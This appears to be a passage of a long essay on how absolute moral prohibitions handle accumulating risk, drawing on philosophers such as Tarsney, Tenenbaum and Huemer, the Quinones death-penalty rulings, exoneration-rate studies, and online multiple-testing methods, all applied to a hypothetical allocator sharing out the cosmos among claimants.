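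An allocator can usually avoid this trap, because refusing everybody carries no risk of wrongful inclusion. Hawley's rule would then only cap the number of inclusions. The trap returns if wrongful exclusion is also absolutely wrong. Suppose the allocator may not take more than a 5% risk of either error, and a thousand claimants each have a 1% chance of being abhorrent. Including more than five would break the limit on wrongful inclusion, but refusing even one would carry a 99% risk of wrongful exclusion. Hawley's rule therefore works for an allocator only if fairness to claimants matters less than keeping abhorrent ones from getting a share.

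### A limit for each person

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch answered Jackson and Smith in 2008 by changing what the limit protects. If the prohibition rests on the rights of individuals, each skier has a claim not to face too high a risk of being killed while innocent. No one person bears both skiers' risks, so nobody's claim grows stronger when the risks are added together. On this view, shooting both is permissible as long as the risk to each is below the limit.

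This answer fits criminal justice well. Courts are almost certain to punish some innocent people every year, but the chance that any particular innocent person will be punished is small, so an individual limit allows millions of trials without a stricter standard of proof. But the answer depends on the risks falling on different people. Lee-Stronach gives the case of a patient with three life-threatening conditions, each of which needs its own drug. If each drug has an independent 4% chance of harming the patient and the limit is 10%, the doctor may give any one of them but not all three, which together carry a risk of about 11.5%. Because all three risks fall on the same person, an individual limit doesn't solve the original puzzle here.

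Huemer's objection concerns risks to many people at once. He imagines Joe, a soldier in a just war who has three ways to end it. Each would save many times more lives than it took. Joe may impose at most a 10% risk on an innocent individual.

| Joe's option | Risk to any one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths | Verdict under the individual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant | 10.1% | 0.1 | Forbidden |
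| Bomb a building with 500 people in it, with a 10% chance that all are innocent and a 90% chance that all are combatants | 10% | 50 | Permissible |
| Let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, with a million innocent people in each | 10% | 1,000,000 | Permissible |

If Joe must either shoot the brother or destroy a random city, the individual limit requires him to destroy the city. Changing the limit does not help, because a similar example can be built for any other figure. The limit fails because choosing victims at random from a large enough group can keep each person's risk low while making mass killing certain.

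Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, gives an example with only one victim. A driver wants to go to a shop for running shoes, but city officials tell him that starting his car will release a virus. At any moment exactly one person in the world is vulnerable to it, and it moves so fast that within an hour it will almost certainly find and kill someone. Each person's risk is about one in seven billion, which would be acceptable to impose on a passenger, but the driver plainly should not go. If the virus kills someone, that person will have had a claim against the driver, who could foresee that somebody would have one.

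These examples damage the view that only individual risk matters. They leave open a weaker view, in which a limit on individual risk is one requirement among others and the expected number of victims also counts. But an allocator that held the weaker view would still need a way to decide how many victims were too many.

### One choice at a time

Tarsney uses *stochastic dominance* to try to justify a limit without assigning numerical weights to right and wrong. One option dominates another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates a ticket that pays $1 if it lands heads. Both have a 50% chance of paying at least $1, but only the first can pay $2.

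In one of Tarsney's examples, someone has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. The outcomes, from best to worst, are keeping a promise, enjoying the game without having promised anything, painting when there was no promise, and breaking a promise. If there is a 50% chance of having promised, painting dominates because it offers even chances of the best and third-best outcomes, while the game offers even chances of the second-best and the worst. If the chance is 49%, painting no longer dominates, because the game offers a 51% chance of at least the second-best outcome and painting offers only 49%.

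This gives a limit of 50% in the simplest cases, but the limit can be lower when the benefits are also uncertain. In Tarsney's example, if the person's team has a one in three chance of losing, and a loss would make the game worse than painting, the limit falls to 40%. Greater uncertainty about the background value of the options can push the limit arbitrarily close to zero.

Tarsney recognises that a limit anywhere near 50% is far too lax for a court, and it would also be too lax for an allocator. If refusing an abhorrent claimant counts as the best outcome and including one as the worst, dominance alone would not rule out a claimant with a 49% chance of being abhorrent. Tarsney presents dominance as a minimum requirement that other principles may add to.

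Tarsney's answer to the puzzle about combined acts does not depend on where the limit lies. He suggests judging each choice by its own prospects, and judging a series only by judging each choice in it. Absolute prohibitions already treat choices separately in other ways. Someone who believes that lying is always wrong should not tell one lie now, even to avoid telling five equally bad lies later. If violations in separate choices don't trade off against each other, Tarsney argues, their risks need not add up either. On this view, shooting both skiers is permissible whenever shooting each one is.

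If the marksman could also have shot the skiers separately, using one bullet makes no difference, because he still has two choices. But if he can only shoot both with one bullet or shoot neither, he has just one choice, and the combined risk exceeds the limit. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive, since whether the same shot with the same risks is permissible depends on whether another bullet was available.

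He accepts that cost because he thinks every alternative is worse, and shows this with a chain of cases:

1. A person may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent stranger in order to save ten others.
2. A thousand people may each do so, for different groups of ten, although at least one innocent person will almost certainly die.
3. One person may do all of this over a lifetime.
4. She may do it all at the same moment.
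5. She may press one button that has the same effect as a thousand separate ones.
6. She may press it even if there are no separate buttons.
7. She may press it if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die.
8. She may press it knowing their names.

The last case involves killing ten known innocents to save ten thousand people, which an absolute prohibition forbids. Anyone who accepts the prohibition but allows some risk has to reject one of the steps. Tarsney rejects the sixth, where a thousand choices become one. An allocator with a limit on its own total risk has to reject the third, because such a limit allows a thousand allocators to each take a risk but doesn't allow one allocator to take them all. Tarsney finds this implausible for individuals, since it would forbid someone to take a risk merely because she had used up more of her lifetime "moral risk budget"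 than others had. It is less strange for a body whose job is to prevent a particular disaster, because that body is responsible for the whole series of risks.

If the allocator follows Tarsney instead, it can include any number of claimants one by one, as long as the risk from each is below the limit. But it may have to reject a treaty that admits them all at once and can only be accepted or refused as a whole, so claimants would have good reason to ask for separate hearings.

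### Repeated acts as a new kind of act

Tenenbaum thinks the mistake is to treat the wrongness of a risky act as the wrongness of the harm multiplied by its probability. That approach is natural for someone who wants to bring about as much of some value as possible. In the theories he defends, absolute prohibitions instead apply to kinds of acts, and killing someone, endangering someone and imposing a trivial risk are different kinds with different rules.

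Probability helps to decide which kind an act belongs to, but it may not be the only factor. Tenenbaum jokes that he is a below-average driver and a terrible shot, so his giving someone a lift might be more likely to kill them than his firing a few shots at them from ten metres away. Even so, only the shots endanger the person in the morally relevant sense.

Under Tenenbaum's rules, a soldier may kill an attacker only if he knows the attacker is not innocent. A numerical limit no longer matters, so the risks in the case of the two skiers do not need to be added up. But a related problem remains for a soldier in a long war. He may know each time he shoots that his target is legitimate, and also know that he will probably kill a civilian by mistake if he goes on long enough. He may fight if he considers each shot separately, but it seems he should not if he considers the whole war.

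Tenenbaum accepts that a series can be wrong even if each act in it is permissible, and regards this as an advantage of his view. An employee may take a dog to work although an unknown colleague has a severe allergy, because the dog would be dangerous only if it and the colleague were stuck in a lift together. If the employee then becomes the building's lift operator and keeps the dog with him all day, each ride is as safe as before, but the total risk is significant. On his view, committing to a series is a separate act that needs its own justification.

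A series of acts can be worse than any one of them, or have a justification that the individual acts lack. Firing six revolvers at someone, each with one bullet in its six chambers, is about as likely to kill them as firing one revolver with four bullets (roughly 67% in both cases), and it is just as wrong. A criminal justice system is different, according to Tenenbaum, because setting one up is essentially a different act from conducting a trial. The system will almost certainly convict some innocent people, but that does not make it wrong in the way that deliberately convicting one innocent person would be.

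It is hard to say whether sharing out the cosmos is more like running a justice system or firing six revolvers. A justice system protects people in a way that no single trial could, and a policy of including many claimants might similarly secure peace between groups that would otherwise fight. But if the policy only adds up separate gains for separate claimants, it has no further benefit that could justify its total risk. On Tenenbaum's approach, an allocator would have to defend the policy as a whole, and showing that each inclusion was safe would not be enough.

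### Weights in place of limits

The problem in the skiers case is general. Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that any theory with a fixed limit, applied to an act without comparing it to the alternatives, must violate at least one of four plausible conditions: that it give a verdict on every act, forbid some acts that are not certain to do wrong, permit some acts that carry a risk, and treat morally equivalent acts alike. The last condition conflicts with the others because permissible risks can add up to the same prospect as a single forbidden act. In one of Lee-Stronach's cases, a society can improve its future by running a small risk every week that a child will live in torment. If the weekly risk is 0.1% and the limit is 5%, the total passes the limit in the 52nd week.

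A fixed limit also doesn't distinguish between the options it forbids. If an allocator with a 5% limit had to give a galaxy to one of two claimants, one with a 6% chance of being abhorrent and the other with a 60% chance, the limit would rule out both, even though the first is clearly the better choice. Lee-Stronach therefore prefers rules that compare the available acts.

One such rule puts avoiding wrong strictly first and uses other benefits only to break ties. An allocator whose sole overriding duty is to avoid wrongful inclusion would then have to refuse everybody, because only refusing everybody removes all risk of it. Lee-Stronach notes that this ranking is severe, since the slightest prospect of doing right outweighs any certainty of doing good.

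Another rule puts an upper bound on the total value of the benefits of wrongdoing, so they can never outweigh a wrong that is certain but can still justify a small enough risk of one. Lee-Stronach defends the bound by arguing that the value of doing good depends partly on not doing wrong to achieve it. For example, happiness that a society obtains by torturing a child may add little or nothing to the moral value of what the society does.

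Such a bound gives the allocator another cap on how many claimants it can include. Suppose each wrongful inclusion counts as a loss of 1,000, and the gains from acceptable claimants can never total more than 900. If every claimant has a 0.1% chance of being abhorrent, each inclusion has an expected loss of 1, so the allocator must stop before it has included 900 claimants, even if a billion apply. But if it judged each inclusion separately, and each was worth 2, it would never stop. Lee-Stronach and Seth Lazar acknowledged this difficulty in a joint paper. According to the summary in Lee-Stronach's thesis, standard expected value theory can handle risk for theories with strict moral priorities, provided there is a principled way to decide whether to judge single acts or sequences of acts.

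Huemer's own remedy is to give up infinite weights. If the certainty of punishing an innocent person counts against an act with a finite weight *W*, a probability *p* of doing so counts against it with weight *p* × *W*. Two convictions are then justified together whenever each is justified alone. This is the expected-cost treatment, and its threshold does not depend on the number of decisions as long as losses add up.

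Huemer adds that justice and individual rights can still be extremely important, and give way only in extreme circumstances. On this view, though, a large enough benefit always justifies a wrong. Tarsney thinks this gives up most of what made absolute prohibitions distinctive, and Tenenbaum doubts that such theories contain any quantity to multiply by a probability. For an allocator, finite weights mean that enough flourishing galaxies would make up for one galaxy of torment. Anyone who thinks no amount of good could do so will reject finite weights and need another answer to the puzzle.

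### Who bears the risk from an included group

These philosophers are not writing about shares of space, so applying their arguments to value systems is an inference. The crucial difference between the cases is who would suffer from a mistake. In criminal trials, each wrongful conviction has a different victim, so a limit on the risk to each person can permit millions of trials. Whether the same is true of wrongful inclusions depends on how far an abhorrent group's harm could spread.

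If each group can harm only those living in its own territory, the individual reply still works. Suppose 10,000 groups receive shares and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being abhorrent. At least one of them is almost certainly abhorrent, but each being lives under only one group and so faces a risk of 0.1%. A limit of 1% for each being would allow any number of such groups to be included.

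The reply fails if every group can harm everybody, for instance by starting a war that spreads everywhere. All the risks then fall on the same beings, like the three drugs given to one patient. The limit on each individual's risk becomes a limit on total risk, so the permitted error rate for each inclusion again shrinks towards zero as the number of groups grows.

Between these extremes, the answer depends on how many groups can reach the same beings. The table assumes 10,000 included groups and a 1% limit on each being's risk.

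| Whom an abhorrent group would harm | Highest error rate for each inclusion |
|---|---|
| Everyone in its own territory and nobody else | 1 in 100 |
| Everyone within its reach, if each being is within reach of 100 groups | 1 in 10,000 |
| Everyone everywhere | 1 in a million |
| One population in a thousand, chosen at random from everywhere | 1 in 1,000 |

In the second row, adding more groups elsewhere in the cosmos does not tighten the standard. The standard in the last row is a thousand times looser than in the row above because random harm spreads the risk thinly. Huemer's objection about the ten cities applies here and also to separate territories, where an individual limit of 1% would reject a single claimant with a 1.1% chance of being abhorrent but accept 10,000 claimants with a 0.9% chance each. The allocator should then expect about ninety wrongful inclusions. An individual limit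 is therefore a poor guide for anyone mainly concerned with how much torment there will be.

Another difference between courts and allocators favours inclusion. A court that convicts an innocent defendant harms him deliberately, even though it doesn't know he is innocent. An allocator that includes an abhorrent group harms nobody deliberately, and the group does the harm. Some absolutists accept the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that intentionally harming the innocent is always wrong, but that sufficient benefits can justify harm that is foreseen and not intended. Huemer argues that this does not rescue a rule about punishing or killing people who may be innocent, because the harm to them is intended and only their innocence is in doubt. The allocator intends no harm, so the doctrine would let it include the group if the benefits were great enough to justify the risk of torment.

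The victims' identity is a more serious problem for the individual reply. A defendant exists before the trial and can object to a risk of wrongful punishment, but the victims of an abhorrent claimant may not exist yet, and may come into existence only because the allocator gave their creators a share. Lee-Stronach distinguishes duties to particular people from duties to whoever turns out to be affected. Aboodi and his colleagues' reply works only for the first kind. If the duty is to whoever turns out to be affected, the risks add up again, and treating many patients can be wrong because at least one of them will probably be harmed.

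Duties to particular people give no clear protection to beings who would not otherwise exist. Such duties seem to permit a harmful choice merely because a different choice would have led to different people, or to none, which philosophers call the *non-identity problem*. The courts that might wrongly convict an innocent person also protect him from crime, but a being that an abhorrent group creates to torment gets nothing from the policy that led to its existence. An allocator that wants to protect such beings has to count them regardless of who they turn out to be, and then the total risk of creating any of them matters even if each group keeps to its own territory.

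## A court that struck down a practice because errors were certain

In July 2002 a federal judge in New York, Jed Rakoff, struck down the federal death penalty because it was bound to kill innocent people sooner or later. The defendants, Alan Quinones and Diego Rodriguez, were awaiting trial for a drug-related murder in the Bronx. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, the Attorney General had decided to seek their execution against the advice of the local federal prosecutor. At a hearing the previous autumn, Rakoff himself had raised the question of whether the Constitution allows a punishment that makes mistakes impossible to correct.

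### Judge Rakoff's argument

Rakoff (2002), in *United States v. Quinones*, began with evidence that juries sentence innocent people to death more often than anyone had supposed. Since 1993, DNA tests had cleared 12 prisoners on death row. Unanimous juries had found all 12 guilty beyond a reasonable doubt, and higher courts had upheld their convictions. Other kinds of evidence had cleared at least 20 more over the previous decade, by what he called a conservative count. One of them left death row after five years, when the state's chief witness confessed to the murder.

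Proof of innocence also tends to come late. The 32 prisoners had waited an average of 7 to 10 years for it, and Rakoff called it "fully foreseeable" that, if executions went ahead, a meaningful number of innocent prisoners would die before their proof arrived. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take anyone's life "without due process of law", and he found that the death penalty broke this rule by cutting off an innocent prisoner's chance to prove his innocence and by creating an undue risk of executing innocent people. Neither defendant had to show that he himself was innocent.

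The government replied that all 32 exonerated prisoners came from state courts and that none of the 31 people sentenced to death under the 1994 federal law had turned out to be innocent. Rakoff thought the federal sample was too small and too recent to show anything, and his figures support the point about size. He compared the 32 exonerations with a pool of between about 800 and 3,700 death row prisoners, which gives a rate of roughly 1% to 4%. At 1%, a group of 31 has a 73% chance of containing no innocent people, and even at 4% the chance is 28%.

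The same small number weakens his own conclusion. At a 4% error rate, only about one of the 31 would be innocent, and that person might never be executed. A "meaningful number" of innocent deaths was foreseeable only over a longer series of cases, either future federal ones or state ones, and he was not ruling on any state law.

The government also argued that Congress had weighed the innocent lives that executions might save by deterring murder against those they might take. Rakoff found no sign of this in the committee reports. He added that such weighing would not be enough, because Congress could override an innocent person's right to keep seeking exoneration only for a far clearer and more compelling need. His position is close to an absolute prohibition.

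### The reversal

In December, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the government's appeal in *United States v. Quinones* (2002). The three judges began with the Fifth Amendment, which refers to capital crimes and to the taking of life, and so recognises that capital punishment may exist. They also relied on *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976), in which the Supreme Court had held that execution is not in itself cruel and unusual punishment under the Eighth Amendment.

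The remaining claim was that a prisoner has a fundamental right to seek exoneration for the rest of his natural life. The appeal judges held that the Supreme Court had already rejected it, above all in *Herrera v. Collins* (1993), when it turned down a Texas prisoner who tried to reopen his case ten years after his conviction. Rakoff had pointed out that five of the nine justices in that case said the Constitution forbids executing the innocent. The appeal judges answered that the Court had only assumed this for the sake of argument, and that even then a prisoner would need extraordinarily strong proof.

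Rakoff had also argued that *Herrera* was out of date because the justices had decided it before most of the DNA exonerations. The Second Circuit found that the new evidence gave a lower court no grounds to act. People had argued for centuries that innocent prisoners would die, "in small or large numbers". Jeremy Bentham made the point in the 1770s, and several members of Congress repeated it in the debates leading up to the 1994 law. The judges concluded that precedent prevented them from striking down the penalty over a "statistical or theoretical possibility that a defendant might be innocent", and that only the Supreme Court could change the law. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Quinones and Rodriguez later received life sentences.

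The appeal decision settled the law but did not answer the moral argument. The judges accepted that any court system is fallible and that innocent people might be executed. But by "possibility" they meant the risk to a single defendant, while Rakoff's claim was about a whole series of cases.

### How often death sentences are mistaken

Rakoff had to work from a list of known exonerations, which leaves out prisoners whose innocence has not been discovered. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, tried to estimate the total number of innocent people. They studied all 7,482 people sentenced to death in the United States from 1973 to 2004. By the end of that period, 943 had been executed, 117 had been exonerated (formally cleared), 298 had died of other causes, 2,675 were in prison on reduced sentences, and 3,449 were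 still on death row.

The 117 exonerations are 1.6% of the sentences, but that figure underestimates the error rate. Many of the prisoners had only recently arrived on death row. Others had left it, and so lost the extra scrutiny that lawyers and judges give a case when a life depends on it. Gross and colleagues found that prisoners no longer facing execution were exonerated at about an eighth of the rate of those who were.

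They therefore used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when some patients drop out of a study. Suppose a thousand people enter death row. Ten are exonerated in the first year, and 490 then have their sentences reduced. Of the 500 who remain, ten are exonerated in the second year. Only 2% of the original thousand have been exonerated, but the chance of exoneration was 1% in the first year and 2% in the second, so a prisoner whose sentence was not reduced had an almost 3% chance of exoneration over the two years.

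Applied to the real data, the method gives a 4.1% chance of exoneration (margin of error 2.8% to 5.2%) for a prisoner who remains under threat of execution for 21.4 years. The researchers consider this a conservative estimate of the share of death sentences imposed on innocent people.

The method assumes that prisoners who left death row were as likely to be innocent as those who stayed. Gross and colleagues doubt this. They expect fewer innocent people among the executed, because courts and governors look hardest at a case as the execution date approaches, and more among those with reduced sentences, because officials often spare a prisoner whose guilt they doubt. When they assumed that none of the executed prisoners would have been exonerated and that those with reduced sentences would have been exonerated at twice the average rate, the estimate rose to 4.4%. The factor of two is their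 judgement. If those prisoners had been exonerated at only the average rate, the estimate would be about 3.3%.

Exoneration is also an imperfect sign of innocence. If a tenth of the exonerated prisoners were guilty, the estimate would fall to 3.7%. But 216 prisoners had been on death row for more than 21.4 years without being exonerated, and the method counts all of them as guilty. Gross and colleagues think the innocent prisoners left out of the count probably outnumber the guilty ones included in it.

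From 1973 to February 2014, 143 people were exonerated after a death sentence. DNA tests after conviction accounted for about 13% of these cases, so routine testing before trial would prevent only a small share of the errors.

### Whether an innocent person has been executed

The 4.1% applies to people sentenced to death. The rate among those executed should be lower, because the system removes many doubtful cases first. If the rates were the same, more than 50 of the 1,320 people executed between 1977 and the time of the study would have been innocent. Gross and colleagues think the number is lower, but consider it "all but certain" that several were innocent. Even three innocent people would be a rate of 0.23%.

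Justice Antonin Scalia gave a much lower figure in the Supreme Court's *Kansas v. Marsh* (2006), putting the error rate for American felony convictions at 0.027%. He took it from Joshua Marquis, an Oregon prosecutor, who shows the calculation in *Counting the Guilty* (2008). Marquis started with 340 prisoners known to be innocent, raised the number to 4,000 to allow for undiscovered cases, and divided by 15 million felony convictions over 15 years.

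Gross and colleagues call the result "silly". Nearly all the known exonerations were for murder or rape, while the 15 million convictions include car theft and tax evasion, where hardly anyone looks for mistakes. They overlook the increase from 340 to 4,000, but that increase was a guess and does not make the two groups comparable. Among death sentences, the 117 known exonerations alone give an error rate nearly sixty times Scalia's figure.

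The historical record gives a rate in between. The Second Circuit cited a study by Hugo Bedau and Michael Radelet, who counted at least 23 innocent people among those executed from 1900 to 1985, though other scholars dispute the count. Ernest van den Haag's *The Ultimate Punishment* (1986) puts the number of executions in that period at 7,000, which makes the rate about 0.33%. The table applies each rate to the 943 people executed from the group that Gross and colleagues studied, treating errors as independent.

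| Error rate among the executed | Where the rate comes from | Expected number of innocent people | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.027% | Scalia's figure for all felonies | 0.25 | 22% |
| 0.33% | Bedau and Radelet's count | 3.1 | 96% |
| 1% | Round number for comparison | 9.4 | Over 99.99% |
| 4.1% | Gross and colleagues, for death sentences | 39 | Almost 100% |

Even at Scalia's rate, there is more than a one in five chance that at least one innocent person was executed. Keeping that chance below 5% over 943 executions would require an error rate of about one in 19,000. Errors with a common cause, such as the flawed hair evidence, would lower the chances in the last column.

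The last two rows have almost the same total risk, but one has four times as many expected deaths. Public opinion may depend more on the number of deaths. *Examining the differential effects of information about the death penalty on retributivists*, a series of experiments in Japan, cites research by Wu in which the effect of error rates on support for the death penalty had a tipping point between 1% and 4.1%. At either rate, an innocent death is practically certain over many executions, so people whose support changes between those rates are probably not reacting to total risk alone.

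### Trucks and executions

Van den Haag accepted that over a long enough period some innocent people would be executed, but he did not think this was a reason to stop. People accept trucking and construction, which also kill innocent bystanders, because the benefits outweigh the unintended deaths. He argued that anyone who thinks the death penalty is just will believe the good of doing justice outweighs the errors, while anyone who thinks it is unjust would reject it even if no innocent person were ever executed.

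His argument amounts to weighing expected harms against benefits, and he admitted in a footnote that enough miscarriages of justice could outweigh the benefits. But his two camps leave out people who think execution may be just for the guilty and still object to the errors. Rakoff's ruling does not depend on whether a guilty murderer deserves to die.

Stephen Markman and Cassell (1988) argued that the death penalty protects far more innocent lives than it takes by mistake, so giving it up because of unavoidable errors would be a "failure of nerve". That argument requires executions to prevent murders that life imprisonment would not. Van den Haag, who supported the death penalty, conceded that nobody had conclusively shown this. A 2012 National Research Council review, cited in Yost's *The Impermissibility of Execution* (2023), found that four decades of studies had not established whether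 the death penalty raises murder rates, lowers them or has no effect. Without the extra deterrence, the main remaining benefit is retribution, and van den Haag said he would keep the penalty for that reason alone.

One reply to the trucking comparison is that an execution is a deliberate killing. *No Intentional Killing Whatsoever*, a discussion of Catholic teaching on the death penalty, separates acts intended to cause death from acts that foreseeably put lives at risk, such as driving or building bridges. Because the state chooses whom it executes and a trucking company doesn't choose whom its trucks kill, a society might tolerate deaths on the road but not wrongful executions. This difference doesn't explain why wrongful imprisonment should be any more acceptable than wrongful execution, since the state imprisons people deliberately too.

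The other reply is that an execution cannot be undone. On its own, this doesn't answer van den Haag either, because nobody can bring back a pedestrian killed by a truck. The case against execution needs both replies. A wrongful execution is both deliberate and beyond remedy, whereas road deaths are unintended and wrongful imprisonment can be partly put right. Execution also has an alternative that keeps most of its practical benefits, which is harder to find for trucking.

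### Why prisons could stay open

Yost explains why an argument from error need not rule out every punishment. He holds that when judges are uncertain which sentence fits a crime, they should risk punishing too lightly rather than too harshly. Taken alone, that rule would eventually free every offender, since ten years is safer than twelve, eight is safer than ten, and so on. Yost avoids this result by adding a principle that the state must be able to remedy its mistakes. It can release a wrongly imprisoned person, pay compensation and give them back control over their life. Because this offsets some of the risk, judges can impose prison sentences despite their doubts.

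Nobody can give back lost years, and a state could compensate an executed person's family. Yost imagines a poor father who might think his own death worthwhile if his daughter received a million dollars for it. But Yost answers that money is only part of a remedy. The state must also return control over the person's life, which it can do for a prisoner but not for someone it has executed.

His argument would forbid a single execution as firmly as a thousand if the court could not rule out a mistake. Numbers mattered to Rakoff because they made a possible mistake foreseeable.

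A court could instead demand stronger proof before an execution. Jon Newman, a federal appeals judge, proposed that trial judges be required to certify that guilt was certain, and Rakoff left open whether that would be enough. Yost doubts that any such rule would work. Some convictions are surely beyond doubt, but courts cannot reliably pick them out, because nobody at the trial knows about a tampered laboratory test or a scientific method not yet invented.

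Rakoff accordingly removed only the death penalty from the case, so the trial could go ahead under the same standard of proof. In Illinois, Governor George Ryan also cited the risk of error when he commuted the sentences of everyone on death row in January 2003, more than 160 people, nearly all to life imprisonment. The state abolished the death penalty in 2011 but continued to send people to prison. Huemer's argument about absolute prohibitions would threaten every kind of punishment, but in both cases the objection was to the one penalty that could not be corrected.

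Abolition keeps innocent prisoners alive, but they can be freed only if lawyers and courts continue to take an interest in their cases. Gross and colleagues conclude that most innocent people sentenced to death have not been exonerated, and that those moved to life sentences probably never will be. Sparing a prisoner from execution can therefore make it less likely that anyone will discover his innocence.

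For an allocator, wrongful inclusion is the error most like a wrongful execution. The allocator could take back an abhorrent claimant's share but could not undo the suffering the claimant had already caused. Wrongful exclusion is more like wrongful imprisonment, since the allocator could admit the claimant later but could not make up for all the lost time. An allocator that followed Rakoff's example would identify the powers whose misuse nobody could reverse and withhold them from everyone. It could still grant limited or revocable shares under an ordinary standard of proof, as long as it kept monitoring how claimants used them.

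## Dividing a fixed error budget among an endless series of decisions

An allocator that gives out permanent shares may want a fixed limit on the chance that any of them goes to an abhorrent claimant. But it must decide on each claimant without knowing how many will follow. Statisticians call the equivalent problem *online* multiple testing, because the tests come one at a time. In a platform trial, for example, new treatments keep joining a medical study that is already running. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022) review about 15 years of work on such problems in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*.

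The allocator's problem translates as follows.

| Statistical term | Meaning for the allocator |
|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | This claimant is abhorrent |
| Rejecting the null hypothesis | Including the claimant |
| False discovery | Wrongful inclusion |
| Level of a test | Highest false-pass rate the allocator permits for this claimant |
| Familywise error rate | Total risk |
| Power | Share of acceptable claimants let in |

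A claimant's *p-value* is the chance that an abhorrent claimant would produce evidence at least as favourable. The allocator includes the claimant if the p-value is no higher than the level of the test.

The earlier ceiling of *d*/*N* applied to per-decision error rates and counted only inclusions. Statisticians instead divide the budget among false-pass rates, so a claimant can use up part of the budget even if the allocator refuses it. But the limit on total risk then holds even if every claimant is abhorrent.

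### Equal parts and shrinking parts

The Bonferroni rule gives each of *n* tests an equal part of the budget. With a 5% budget and 1,000 claimants, each test has a level of 0.005%. The allocator has to fix *n* in advance, so nothing is left for claimant 1,001. If the allocator plans for a million claimants and only a thousand come, each test is a thousand times stricter than necessary.

With *alpha-spending*, the allocator doesn't need to know *n*. *Cost-aware Generalized α-investing for Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) credits John Tukey and Henry Braun with the idea, in 1994, of starting with a fixed amount of "α-wealth" to spend on tests. The allocator gives each test a smaller part than the last, as in the falling schedules described earlier, and the parts add up to the whole budget. If the parts are proportional to 1/*i*², test *i* has a level of 5% × 6/(π²*i*²). The first test gets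 3.0%, the tenth 0.03% and the thousandth about 3 in 100 million.

How much this hurts acceptable claimants depends on the evidence. Suppose the allocator gives each claimant a score that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for abhorrent claimants and 4 for acceptable ones. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (Tian and Ramdas, 2020) uses the same gap in many simulations.

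| Place in the queue | Level of the test | Chance that an acceptable claimant gets in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 72% |
| 100 | 3 in a million | 30% |
| 1,000 | 3 in 100 million | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 100 trillion | 0.02% |

If all the claimants were acceptable, this allocator would let in about 170 of the first thousand under alpha-spending, 1,300 of the first million, and only about 3,300 from an endless queue. The Bonferroni rule would let in about 540 of a thousand or 92,000 of a million, provided the allocator knew the number in advance. Tian and Ramdas prove that if the quality of the evidence stays the same, the expected number of correct inclusions is finite for any schedule proportional to 1/*i* raised to a fixed power above 1. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) uses the term *alpha-death* for the point after which nearly every test fails.

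Shrinking the error levels more slowly helps late claimants and hurts early ones slightly. In *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials*, Yao, Robertson and Jaki (2026) give the *i*th test a share of the budget proportional to 1/*i*^1.6. This lowers the first test's level from 3.0% to 2.2%. The thousandth test's level is about 3.5 in 10 million, and its chance of success rises from 8% to 17%. Tian and Ramdas show that the best exponent gets closer to 1 as the queue gets longer, but the levels still shrink towards zero.

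### Why arrival order decides who gets in

In the example above, a claimant with a 98% chance if judged first would have an 8% chance if judged thousandth, with the same values and evidence. Claimants therefore have reason to rush, and a group that takes longer to organise, or whose signal has further to travel, loses through no fault of its own.

Alpha-spending also leaves the queue open to sabotage. A refused claimant uses up a place just as an included one does, so a rival could submit 999 hopeless applications to push a strong claimant down to thousandth place.

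The allocator can divide the budget among claimants in any way, whatever their order of arrival, as long as the parts add up to the budget and it sets each claimant's level before seeing that claimant's evidence. It could reserve part of the budget for distant groups, or collect claimants for a while and draw lots for their places. Tian and Ramdas also derive the best division for cases where the likely strength of the evidence and the chance that a claimant is acceptable vary in a known way from test to test. Such a schedule would favour claimants who looked promising beforehand, so any prejudice in the allocator's first impressions would affect claimants' chances.

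Clinical trial designers face the same issue. Zehetmayer, Posch and Koenig (2021), in *Online control of the False Discovery Rate in group-sequential platform trials*, ran simulations with the effective treatments arriving first, last or in random order. Yao and colleagues say that the order of entry may be important but do not examine it.

### Getting part of the budget back

Alpha-spending wastes part of the error budget on acceptable claimants, since including them is never an error. If a tenth of the claimants are abhorrent and spread at random through the queue, the total risk of including any abhorrent claimant under a 5% budget is at most about 0.5%.

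One way to recover some of this is *online fallback*, which passes the level of each successful test on to later claimants. If the inclusion was right, it used none of the budget. If it was wrongful, the allocator has already made the error it wanted to avoid, and further errors can't break the limit again. The method works even when the evidence about different claimants is related. Tian and Ramdas found that it made almost no difference when the acceptable claimants were spread evenly through the queue, but helped noticeably when they were bunched at the front.

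Their more powerful method, called ADDIS-Spending (for "adaptive discarding"), recovers budget from refusals too. It works in four steps, using the settings they recommend:

1. The allocator sets the level for the next claimant at a quarter of what alpha-spending would give to the claimant's current place.
2. It calculates the p-value and includes the claimant if the p-value is no higher than the level.
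3. If the p-value is above 1/2, the claimant looks so bad that the allocator discards it at no cost. If the p-value is at most 1/4, the claimant is probably acceptable, and again there is no cost.
4. Only a p-value between 1/4 and 1/2 moves the next claimant one place down the schedule.

The p-value of a borderline abhorrent claimant is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it lands in the middle zone a quarter of the time. The method deducts four times the level from the error budget when that happens and nothing otherwise, which covers the average risk. Abhorrent claimants that look worse than borderline mostly have p-values above 1/2, and the method discards them.

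Suppose a tenth of the claimants in the earlier example are abhorrent, with scores averaging 0. By the time the thousandth claimant arrives, only about 25 earlier claimants will have fallen in the middle zone, so the allocator treats it as the twenty-sixth. If it is acceptable, it has about a 40% chance of getting in, compared with 8% under plain alpha-spending. The first claimant's chance falls from 98% to 94%. If half the claimants are abhorrent, the thousandth claimant's chance is about 18%.

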